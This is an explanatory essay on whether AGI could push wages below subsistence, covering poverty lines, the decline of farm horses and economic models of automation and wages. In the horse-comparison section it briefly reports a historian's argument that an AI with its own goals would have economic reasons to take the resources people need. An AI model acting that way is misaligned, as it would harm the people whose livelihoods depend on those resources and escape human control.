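# Guaranteed Subsistence When Human Labor Has No Market Value

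## What does it mean for a person's labor to be worth less than their keep?

Most people who own little live by selling their work. Guaranteed subsistence is the idea that everyone should have what they need to stay alive, even if their work no longer earns enough to pay for it. The idea is old, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that together with robots can replace people in every kind of work, has made it more urgent. Such machines might do any job for less than it costs to feed and house a person.

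Suppose that Marta earns $6,000 a year packing orders in a warehouse, and her brother sends her another $1,000 a year. She has $1,200 in savings and owns nothing else that anyone would buy. Where she lives, the cheapest food, housing, heating and medicine that will keep her alive cost $10,000 a year. Her income falls $3,000 a year short, and her savings will cover that gap for just under five months.

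The food, room, heating and medicine are Marta's *subsistence*, the goods a person must consume to stay alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, defines it similarly as the bare minimum that sustains human life. Marta's *reservation need* is the income, from any source, that she must have to buy those goods at current prices, which is $10,000 for now. The goods she needs hardly change, but her reservation need changes whenever their prices do. If the price of everything on her list rises by a fifth, she needs $12,000 to buy the same goods.

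The warehouse pays Marta so little because one more packer adds little to its revenue. Suppose nine packers bring in $200,000 a year and ten bring in $206,000, because the tenth has to share the same conveyor belt. The *marginal product* of packing, the extra output from one more unit of an input, is then $6,000, although the average packer accounts for $20,600. In a competitive market, the marginal product sets the pay, regardless of what Marta needs to eat. An employer who paid the tenth packer more would lose money on the hire, and if the ten are interchangeable, none of them can hold out for more than the tenth would accept. Machines for hire also limit her pay. If a robot packs the same boxes for $6,000 a year, no employer gains by paying a person $6,001.

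A *stake* is an income-yielding asset, or a share in one, that someone gives to a person or holds for them. A $75,000 stake with a 4% return would pay Marta $3,000 a year and close her gap exactly without raising her wage. After the rise in prices, the same stake would leave her $2,000 short.

A *floor* is an arrangement meant to keep everyone's income or consumption from falling below subsistence. A stake can serve as a floor, as can a law that tops up every income to $10,000, or a public kitchen and hostel open to anybody. The kitchen has an advantage over a fixed sum when prices rise, because it provides the meal itself. Today's floors leave many people out. According to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*, more than half the world's people had at least one social protection benefit in 2023, but 3.8 billion had none, and only 16.7% of the unemployed had any. One benefit may also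 not be enough to live on.

### Worthless labor, low wages and hunger

Discussions of AI and work easily confuse three claims: that human labor has no market value, that it has some value but pays less than subsistence, and that people go without food or another necessity. Let *w* be a person's wage over a year, *y* everything else they can spend that year (including savings and gifts), and *R* their reservation need. The first claim holds when *w* = 0, the second when 0 < *w* < *R*, and the third when *w* + *y* < *R*. The first two exclude each other, and neither implies the third. Going without a necessity does require a wage below *R*, since *y* cannot be negative, but it does not require labor to be worthless. In the last row of the table, *R* covers two people, so a wage that would keep only one of them alive is still below *R*.

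| Person | *w* | *y* | *R* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shareholder whom nobody would hire | $0 | $14,000 | $10,000 | Her labor is worthless and she lives well enough |
| Marta with the stake, savings untouched | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | Her wage is below subsistence and she eats |
| Marta without the stake | $6,000 | $2,200 | $10,000 | She runs out of money during the year |
| A clerk with a child to feed | $13,000 | $0 | $17,000 for two | His wage covers his own keep, and the household still goes short |

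Barnett remarks that a job can always be "created" for someone who will accept a low enough wage. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives a simple model in which output is *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is traditional capital such as buildings, *L* is human labor and *M* is machines that can do whatever people do. Because *L* and *M* add together, a unit of each is worth the same, and the pay of both falls as machines are added. This is a reason to expect low pay, but it does not by itself imply zero pay.

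A wage of zero becomes realistic once employing a worker has costs besides the wage. If supervising and insuring Marta takes $6,500 a year and her packing brings in $6,000, nobody will hire her at any wage. A minimum wage can have the same effect. If the law forbids paying less than $15,000, a person who adds $6,000 gets no offer. But for someone who owns nothing, the difference between $6,000 and zero mostly decides how soon the money runs out, so the threshold that matters is *R*. For the same reason, it doesn't settle much to reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, and so something to trade. As both Barnett and Korinek point out, this counts against *w* = 0 but not against *w* < *R*.

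Low wages lead to hunger only if *y* is also small. Barnett says explicitly that he does not predict starvation, since dividends, government welfare or charity could keep people alive, even comfortable, when their wages could not. Retirement already works like this. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) notes in a footnote that a retired person who spends their savings may have no income and still consume a good deal, whereas nobody can live on zero consumption. Whether Marta eats depends on what others give her and on what the economist Amartya Sen called her exchange entitlement, which is everything she can get by trading what she owns, including her labor.

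### Two poverty lines

People who want a real figure in place of Marta's $10,000 usually turn to a poverty line. Two are in wide use, but neither is strictly the price of subsistence.

The lower one is the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $3.00 per person per day, or $1,095 a year. The line is in international dollars at 2021 prices. Each buys what one US dollar bought in the United States that year, so the line represents roughly the same quantity of goods everywhere. As the World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* explains, the figure comes from the median of the national poverty lines in low-income countries; the Bank does not calculate it from a diet. According to Our World in Data, the Bank had comparable lines for 23 such countries, ranging from about $1.50 to $5 a day, and rounded the median of $3.04 to $3. The line therefore measures what the governments of very poor countries typically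 count as poor.

The World Bank's extreme poverty line can rise even when people need no more food than before. In June 2025 the Bank raised the line 40% from $2.15 a day, when inflation accounted for only 11%. Most of the rise came from governments that had raised their own poverty lines. Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues explain in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*, the World Bank paper behind the change, that countries did this because better household surveys had begun to record more consumption. The revision added 125 million people to the count of the extremely poor.

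Whether $3 a day is "enough to stay alive" depends a good deal on how long the person is supposed to live. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people living on less than that at 811 million in 2026, so people can evidently stay alive below the line, at least for a time. Yet Our World in Data (2026) describes $3 a day as much lower than the cost of a healthy diet alone. Both can be true, because a person may live for years on food that slowly harms them.

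The US federal poverty guideline is far higher. For 2026 it is $15,960 a year for one person and $33,000 for a family of four in the 48 contiguous states (Federal Register, 2026). The figure for one person is almost $44 a day, more than fourteen times the World Bank's line, though inflation since 2021 explains a little of the gap. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and other federal programs use the guideline to decide who is eligible, some at a multiple such as 125% or 185%.

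*The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher, 1997) recounts how Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration derived the thresholds from the cost of food in 1963 and 1964. She started with the cheapest of the Agriculture Department's four food plans, a nutritionally adequate diet intended for "temporary or emergency use". A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the cost of the plan by three. For two people she used a multiplier of 3.7, and she derived the figure for one person from the figure for two. She did not price rent, fuel or clothing. Instead, she assumed that if a family cut all its spending in proportion until its food spending matched the plan, its spending on everything else would also be minimal but adequate. Orshansky held that one could state with confidence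 "how much, on an average, is too little", but she did not present the thresholds as a survival minimum or an adequate income.

Since 1969 the government has adjusted these thresholds only for overall consumer prices. If food and rent rise faster than other prices, the guideline will rise less than the reservation need, and people on a floor that is tied to the guideline or adjusted the same way will fall behind even if no one votes for a cut.

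The two lines differ so much partly because the reservation need depends on where a person has to live. Someone who could survive on $3 a day elsewhere cannot rent a room and eat on that amount in an American city, where no shelter is that cheap. Marta's $10,000 falls between the two lines. The World Bank's figure is too low to serve as a floor for people in rich countries. The federal guideline is probably generous as a measure of bare survival, but overestimating the need is safer than underestimating it.

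### Two ways to lose a floor

Suppose Marta has her $75,000 stake and falls ill. The hospital wants $40,000. She sells the stake to an investor for $50,000, pays the bill, and has $10,000 left, which covers her yearly gap for a little over three years. After that, she again has nothing to cover it. Nobody cheated her, and she may well have been right to accept the offer at the time, but she has sold her own floor. She would also lose it if she pledged the stake as security for a loan she could not repay, or gave it to a persuasive relative.

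Marta can also lose her floor without her consent. A legislature with other uses for the money could cut her payment from $3,000 to $1,000, or leave it unchanged for twenty years while prices double. A new government might seize the underlying assets, or the people who run the fund might pay themselves first. In each case, people with more power than Marta decide that she will get less, and she has nothing to offer or threaten that would change their minds.

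A ban on selling the stake does little to protect it from seizure. Lawmakers can make the stake *inalienable*, which means that the holder cannot sell, pledge or give it away. That would have stopped Marta's sale to the investor (and left her with no way to pay the hospital), but it would not stop the same lawmakers from halving the dividend. They can also *entrench* the stake in law so that an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. This makes a cut harder to pass but does not prevent a sale, and neither measure stops someone powerful enough to ignore the law.

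For now Marta has some leverage. If she walks out, the warehouse loses $6,000 a year, and if all the packers walk out together, it loses much more. Once machines can replace every packer at no extra cost, a walkout costs the owner nothing. She may still have a vote, and perhaps some people's sympathy. It is much harder to tell whether votes and sympathy can sustain a subsistence guarantee, when the people who rely on it have nothing left to bargain with, than whether a rich economy could afford one.

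### Where things stand in late 2026

Human labor still commands a wage, though AI is taking on paid work quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model the company released in November. The index leaves out all physical work, and it doesn't show whether a model that can complete a single commission could hold down a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work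 tasks and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The US labor market looks weak but has not collapsed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, that the labor force shrank by about 178,000, and that hourly pay had risen 3% in a year while inflation was 3.7%. But the economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points out that the economy has gained an average of 47,000 jobs a month since September, enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is near zero. The question of guaranteed subsistence is therefore what would happen to people like Marta if wages in general fell below *R*, which Barnett gave roughly a one-in-three chance of happening within twenty years.

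## Why did the number of working horses collapse, and how far does the comparison with people hold?

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a history of the farm tractor. The animals could work as well as before, but engines had made their work so cheap that it no longer paid for their feed and care. Marta would be in roughly the same position if machines pushed her wage below *R*. People who worry about AI often make this comparison, and others usually reply, correctly, that a person is not a horse. Some of the differences could keep wages up, while others only help people to live without wages.

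### Sixty years of the comparison

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, asked in a 1965 book what had happened to the horses and their jobs. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts his answer that horses existed only as long as the market had a use for them. When demand for horses fell, the supply soon fell too, which does not necessarily happen with workers. Simon thought technical progress would raise wages as long as interest rates held steady.

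The economist Wassily Leontief was more pessimistic. In 1982 he wrote that human labor had always been the principal factor of production and that there were reasons to think it would not remain so (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015), he argued that a displaced worker was no more certain to find another job than a displaced horse had been. Lower pay could delay the adoption of machines, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the adoption of tractors, but only for a while, because tractors keep improving and rations can fall only so far.

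US unemployment was above 10% in late 1982 but soon fell, and many economists came to treat the comparison between people and horses as a failed prediction. The comparison returned in 2015, when Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that someone in the early 1900s could have cited decades of growing horse numbers as proof that machines would never put horses out of work. The same year, in *What would "peak human" look like?*, Bradford DeLong challenged the standard argument that technology lowers prices, consumers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates jobs for displaced workers. He observed that this argument applies just as well to horses and the oats, apples and grooming they need.

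More recently, the horse has become a standard example in arguments about AI. In a Hoover Institution interview, the historian Matthew Lowenstein uses it to argue that an AI with its own goals would have strong economic reasons to take the resources people need, even if it had nothing against them. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok had claimed that people's work would keep some value after AGI, and many readers replied by bringing up horses. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) makes the fullest case that people will fare better than horses did.

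### How many horses there were

The published figures don't quite match, mostly because some count only horses, some add mules, and some leave out animals not on farms. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give more than 21 million "horses and mules" for 1900 but three million "horses" for 1960. The 1960 figure almost certainly includes mules too, since Olmstead and Rhode count just under 3 million horses and mules on farms that year.

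Olmstead and Rhode's peak of 26.7 million covers only farms. Another 3.45 million animals worked elsewhere in 1910, largely in cities and mines, and their number fell to 2.13 million by 1920 and 380,000 by 1925. Including them would put the national peak at about 29 million. The farm count is the easiest to follow over time, and it fell 89% in 42 years, or about 5% a year.

### Why canals and railways had not done it already

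The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee note, even though railways replaced the stagecoach over the same period.

A horse towing a canal barge can move about fifty times as much as a horse with a cart. Canals would have put most carthorses out of work if the amount of freight had stayed the same, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more. Railways were a more direct threat, and on some routes they nearly eliminated horse-drawn coaches. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations, and Lowenstein says this short-distance work grew by more than the long-distance work that horses lost. In England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851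 and 1901.

The railway was a substitute for horses in long-distance haulage but a complement to them in local delivery, where more trains meant more work for horses. The internal combustion engine replaced horses in both tasks. Trucks could carry goods from the station to the shop, so growth in freight no longer created work for horses. Lowenstein dates the turning point to about 1920, but the change still took decades because farmers first needed paved roads, trucks and harvesting machines. Some people had wrongly predicted the end of the horse when canals, railways and even bicycles arrived, but those errors did not mean that the next prediction would also be wrong.

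### What tractors could and could not do

The first gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, according to White's (2008) economic history of the tractor. They could plow, but they were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Plowing accounted for about 60% of the annual power needed to grow wheat, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for plowing. An early tractor could therefore replace the extra horses, but farmers still needed the rest of the team for other work.

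Tractors then took over the remaining tasks one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 had enough clearance to work among growing crops and could power the equipment it towed. Rubber tires, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and for moving between scattered fields. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, though in 1940 four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

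| Share of US farms with | 1940 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0% | 17.4% |
| Both | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| A tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 24.7% |

Falling prices for horses and feed also slowed the switch to tractors. As tractors spread, farmers bid less for horses, and by 1925 a grown horse cost less than half of what it had in 1915, after inflation. Each horse had needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, so tractors also freed land for other crops. Crop prices fell, and with them the price of feed, the largest expense of keeping a horse. Some Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to the South, where cheap animals helped delay the adoption of tractors further.

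For years, studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode think this misled later historians, because the price of horses was falling to whatever level kept them competitive. The number of horses still working also made their prospects look much better than they were. By the mid-1920s horses still did most of the work, but in most years they made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power farmers bought.

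Cheaper feed probably failed to save working horses partly because feed was not the only cost. A horse also needs a stable, shoes, a veterinarian and a good deal of someone's time, whether or not it works that day, and cheaper hay does not reduce those costs. American farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of a horse

The principle of comparative advantage says that two parties can produce more together if each does the work for which it gives up less of something else, even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing even though the tractor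 is better at both jobs.

Suppose a farmer with one horse and one tractor has 3 acres to plow every day and can sell any amount of hauling. If the horse plows 1 acre, the tractor plows the other 2 in two fifths of the day and hauls 30 ton-miles in the time left. Without the horse, the tractor plows all 3 acres and hauls only 20 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul by itself. The tractor runs all day in both cases, so its own costs don't change.

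A horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day is worth keeping only if 10*p* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the price of hauling per ton-mile and *c* is the daily cost of the horse's upkeep. Suppose hauling sells for 20 cents per ton-mile at first, and the horse needs 90 cents' worth of feed and 60 cents' worth of care and stabling a day. Then tractors spread, the price of hauling drops to 5 cents, and the price of feed halves.

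| | Hauling, per ton-mile | The horse adds | Feed | Other upkeep | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tractors spread | $0.20 | $2.00 | $0.90 | $0.60 | +$0.50 |
| After tractors spread | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.60 | −$0.55 |
| If feed cost nothing | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.60 | −$0.10 |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in all three rows. It plows an acre a day, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But after the price of hauling drops, the farmer would be better off without the horse even if its feed were free.

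A person in the horse's position might well keep the job. The farmer must pay for all of the horse's upkeep or none of it, whereas an employer can pay a person 50 cents and leave them to find the other 55 cents of their upkeep elsewhere. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed at wages too low to live on, as Barnett and Korinek both point out.

### Most of the missing horses were never born

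The number of working horses fell mostly because breeders stopped producing replacements, rather than through mass slaughter. Olmstead and Rhode calculate the ratio of the price of a grown horse to the cost of raising a colt. When the ratio is below one, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one. They estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by about 7% to 9%.

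Breeders cut back quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that farmers were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the stock. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

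Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 19,000, or 6%, were slaughtered in federally inspected plants. The share rose later in the decade but never reached half. These figures exclude any animals killed elsewhere. Still, Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers were attached to their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor, which must have slowed the change.

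Nobody can adjust the number of people this way, because people decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas a horse's owner decides whether it breeds. People are therefore safe from the drop in breeding that eliminated most horses, but this doesn't protect their wages. Fewer colts meant less competition for the remaining horses. A human workforce shrinks slowly even when births fall, since its members may live another fifty years and need to eat throughout. Leontief therefore expected new technology to cause unemployment unless the supply of labor also fell. Even a smaller workforce may not help much if machines can do the same work, because the supply of machines would keep growing.

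### Differences that could keep wages up

Tabarrok first argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. In his strict sense, a perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every task. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists does not qualify, however good it is. Even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. As long as this ratio varies across tasks, people can specialize in whatever AI is relatively worst at, and each person will produce more when there are more AIs.

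The history of the tractor weakens this argument. Tabarrok says that engines were about 100 times better than horses at all of their tasks, but for about twenty years tractors were good at plowing and nearly useless between rows. They became close substitutes for horses only after engineers had worked on the tasks they did badly. Even an imperfect substitute can make a horse not worth keeping. In the farmer's accounts, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at plowing and ten times as good at hauling, so the horse does gain from specializing, but its work is still worth less than its upkeep costs. Tabarrok accepts the underlying point that people may produce more goods and yet earn less if the price of those goods falls by more than their output rises.

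His second argument is that technology and investment will make people more productive, as they did for farmers, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This slightly understates what technology did for horses, because better equipment raised their productivity for a century. White lists the plows, planters, mowers and reapers that horses pulled by 1900, and breeders had also made the animals bigger and stronger. Unlike horses, though, people can learn another trade, and Tabarrok expects them to move up as AI takes over their old tasks, for example to run a research lab or a company with AI staff.

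People's ability to learn new jobs is a real advantage over horses, and it largely explains why earlier machines did not ruin workers. DeLong argues that every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed something to control it, and human brains were by far the best thing available. AGI would remove that advantage by definition, since it could learn the new job as well, perhaps sooner. Investors could also choose, for the first time, between buying better tools for a person and putting the same money into a process that needs no people. They would buy the tools only if the return was at least as high.

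In his third argument, Tabarrok expects people, who own the AIs, to spend much of the proceeds on other people's work. Horses bought nothing, and the wealth that engines created was spent mostly on things horses could not provide. When something becomes nearly free, people tend to spend what they save on whatever is still expensive, such as restaurant service and health care. Some customers will pay extra for handmade goods, and the law may reserve certain jobs for humans. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider the wish for human contact the strongest reason to think human labor won't disappear soon. Fans want to watch human athletes, and therapists help partly by forming a bond with their clients.

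Of the three, this seems the most durable, because a better machine does not help if the customer wants a person. But it is unclear how many people could live on such work. Nobody cares who packs Marta's boxes, and to become a coach or a waiter she would need customers with money to spare. Brynjolfsson and McAfee see a "real possibility" that demand for human work will fall short in the long run. They were confident that machines would not take over the remaining human skills within a decade, but they wrote that in 2015. They also note that unlimited demand from customers does not guarantee jobs for people, since demand for transport has grown enormously without creating work for horses.

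Barnett and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both replied to Tabarrok that wages could still fall below subsistence. Tabarrok's three arguments make this less likely, but none rules it out. He says his case is "not a mathematical deduction" and describes two ways it could fail, both of which he considers unlikely. Robots with roughly human intelligence might replace many workers without making the economy much richer, or people might spend most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds that only AI can produce.

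### Differences that matter when wages fail

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them and live on the profits. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call this a critical difference, but they also quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned virtually nothing, generally little more than 5% of all wealth. DeLong ends his essay by asking what will happen to people who don't own machines if a person at the margin is no longer worth their feed and care.

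People can also vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that Leontief "missed a number of important differences" between humans and horses, but he had raised voting himself. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason" and, in a democracy, vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put all 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged it to the defense budget. He was predicting what a market would do if nobody intervened. Voters can move income from people who own machines to people who don't, though this does not make anyone's labor more productive. They can also try to protect wages by restricting the machines, but Leontief thought that favoring labor-intensive methods would do more harm than good.

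The last difference on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's list is that people can revolt, whereas horses accepted their fate with "not a murmur of protest". The threat of revolt might win people an income, but, like the vote, it would not make employers want to hire them again. Leontief proposed sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours and making up the lost pay from outside the market. He warned against making it up through higher hourly wages, because more expensive labor would lead employers to adopt machines faster.

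## Could machines push wages below the cost of living?

Economists who model full automation mostly agree that output would grow much faster and that the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, would fall. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed several strands of this research and found both results robust. Wages are harder to predict. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labor share, so if output per worker grows tenfold while the labor share falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the average wage stays the same. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that theory alone does not settle which change would be larger, because the answer depends on assumptions that people with strong opinions often overlook.

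### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Teaching economics, for example, includes preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. In its model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain difficulty, and that limit rises each year. Output requires all the tasks together, so doing much more of one adds little unless the others increase too.

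Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 people, and a machine is exactly as productive as a person at any task it can do. When machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those has 12.5 machines working on it, while each of the other 20 has only five people. People are scarcer where they are needed, so a person earns more than a machine. When machines can do 91 tasks, every task has about 11 workers of one kind or the other, and a person earns the same as a machine. Beyond that point, some people have to take up tasks that machines also do. In general, people earn more than machines as long as

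*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*),

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of people and *Φ* the fraction of tasks that machines can do.

Automation raises wages at first, because it puts plentiful machines to work on tasks that were holding back output, but later lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85% as that share rises from 83% to 91%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that a collapse is far off.

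Investment works in the other direction. More machines on the automated tasks make people scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They grow for good, along with output, at about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
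| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A sudden burst that leaves many hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The last case matters for designing a floor because even if wages eventually recover, people need something to live on for several years, and Marta's savings last less than five months.

Once machines can do every task, more investment no longer raises wages. Extra machines make workers more valuable while some task still needs people, but after that they only add to the supply of labor. The wage then equals *A*, the model's level of technology, however much people save. With Korinek and Suh's simulation values, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output at the start to 0.50 after full automation, a drop of 64%. That drop would cut a $60,000 salary to about $21,000, still above Marta's reservation need of $10,000, and a $20,000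 salary to about $7,100, below that need.

These figures deserve little confidence. Trammell objects that nothing in theory justifies the low final wage, because an equally reasonable way of taking the model to full automation would give a different number. He says he confirmed this with Korinek. He compares the arrival of robots to a rise in population. If investment keeps pace, each worker, human or robot, has as much equipment as before, and wages need not change. Wages rise if robots are expensive to build compared with the equipment workers use, and fall if robots are cheap. The simulations also hold *A* constant. If AI speeds up research, *A* will grow and wages will grow with it. At 10% a year, the wage would return to its starting level about eleven years after the collapse, but at 2% a year it would take more than fifty.

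### What it costs to replace a worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the final wage a more concrete meaning. It assumes that computers will be able to do any work with enough *compute*, or computing power, and that the amount of compute keeps growing. Even so, a server that is packing boxes cannot design drugs at the same time, so using compute for one task means giving up what it could have produced elsewhere. If replacing Marta takes a tenth of a server, and a whole server could produce $60,000 worth of something else in a year, her work is worth $6,000 a year.

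Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, must increase for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up as compute grows. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where it pays less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If it paid more, someone would automate it, so the cost of replacement sets a ceiling on every wage.

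His figures give a rough idea of how much compute this involves. Restrepo puts the total for all the world's computers at 10<sup>21</sup> flops (arithmetic operations per second), from a 2023 estimate, and a human brain at between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. Together, then, the computers would match between a thousand and a million brains, and compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match all eight billion. That would take about 35 to 62 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, when compute grew a thousandfold. It would take about 6 to 12 years if all computing grew as fast as the compute behind leading AI systems, which Korinek and Suh say doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. After that, the labor share in Restrepo's model falls below half and keeps falling toward zero.

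Wages can still be good when labor's share of income is tiny, though. Marta's wage is capped by the price of the compute that could replace her. If her job takes 10<sup>15</sup> flops, she can earn $10,000 a year only if that much computing power rents for at least $10,000 a year. If it takes 10<sup>18</sup>, a rent of $10 a year for each 10<sup>15</sup> flops is enough. Nobody knows where in this range a typical job falls, and packing boxes may take far less computing than a whole brain is capable of. Better software also lowers the cap, because it lets a machine do the same job with less compute.

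Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. A small but representative group of them could move to a zone without it and produce what people produced before. In an efficient economy, their work must be worth at least that much where they are, or moving them would increase output. But the earlier economy in his proof has no compute, so the proof does not show that people would keep the extra pay they now get from working with computers. It also covers only workers' total pay, so some could lose while others gain. And if people in the zone needed land or anything else that the AGI economy also used, they might not be able to afford it.

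*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) had made a more optimistic argument from the same starting point. As long as compute is limited, its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people, who may be well paid for it. Suppose a computer able to do Marta's job could earn $80,000 a year designing drugs. Its owner wouldn't use it to pack boxes unless her pay rose above $80,000. However, this only raises the maximum she could earn before a computer competed with her. If one more packer still adds just $6,000 to the warehouse's revenue, she earns $6,000.

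A reader objected on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that AI will probably become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels did. Cheaper production alone does not refute Smith, because the wage depends on what the least valuable computer in use can earn. In Restrepo's model, that amount declines as compute spreads but levels off above zero. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid human work possible, not certain. Such work requires limits on AI that do not also apply to people. A shortage of chips meets that condition, but a shortage of electricity or land does not, because people need those too.

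Wages could also reach the same end by different paths. If compute is the main constraint, Restrepo expects them to change gradually, which gives people time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly once machines can do all of their tasks. Until then, people whose work machines can't do earn a large premium. Fortune (2026) says this premium strongly resembles the high pay that electricians and plumbers now get, especially on data-center sites. If the comparison is right, their premium will last only until machines can do their work too.

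### Why wages might have to rise

Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that technical progress raises wages. The following example is based on the version of his argument in Digitopoly. Suppose that $100 worth of output takes five hours of work and $50 of capital, which wears out within the year, and that interest is 10%. The capital costs $55 with interest, and competition leaves $45 for the workers, or $9 an hour. If an invention cuts the capital needed to $40, the capital costs $44 and the workers get $56, or $11.20 an hour. If an invention instead halves the hours, the workers get $18 an hour. The owners of capital make no lasting gain in either case, because whenever they earn more than 10%, other people save more and compete with them.

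Simon saw one exception. Suppose a new method takes one hour of work and $80 of capital. At the old wage and interest rate it costs $97, so firms want to adopt it, but it uses eight times as much capital per hour of work as the old method. If savings cannot grow enough, firms bid up the interest rate. At about 14.3%, both methods break even and the wage is $8.57, slightly less than before.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, a paper that came out in a journal in 2019, reached Simon's result independently and extended it to many goods and many kinds of workers. They compare economies that have settled down with better or worse technology, and they make three main assumptions:

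- Doubling all inputs doubles output.
- Markets are competitive.
- The interest rate stays the same.

Under these conditions, better technology must raise the real wage of at least one kind of worker. It also raises the average real wage if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show that they have become cheaper. Everybody gains if people can move freely between occupations. Otherwise, some may lose badly, and employers may not want certain workers even at a wage of zero.

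Caselli and Manning also describe how their result could fail. Technology might weaken competition and let firms raise their markups. The gains might go to the owners of some other scarce input, such as land or a rare earth. The interest rate might rise, although they don't see why new technology would cause that. And if robots could do everything people can, labor would no longer be scarce, and they could not use their method to work out how wages would change during the transition.

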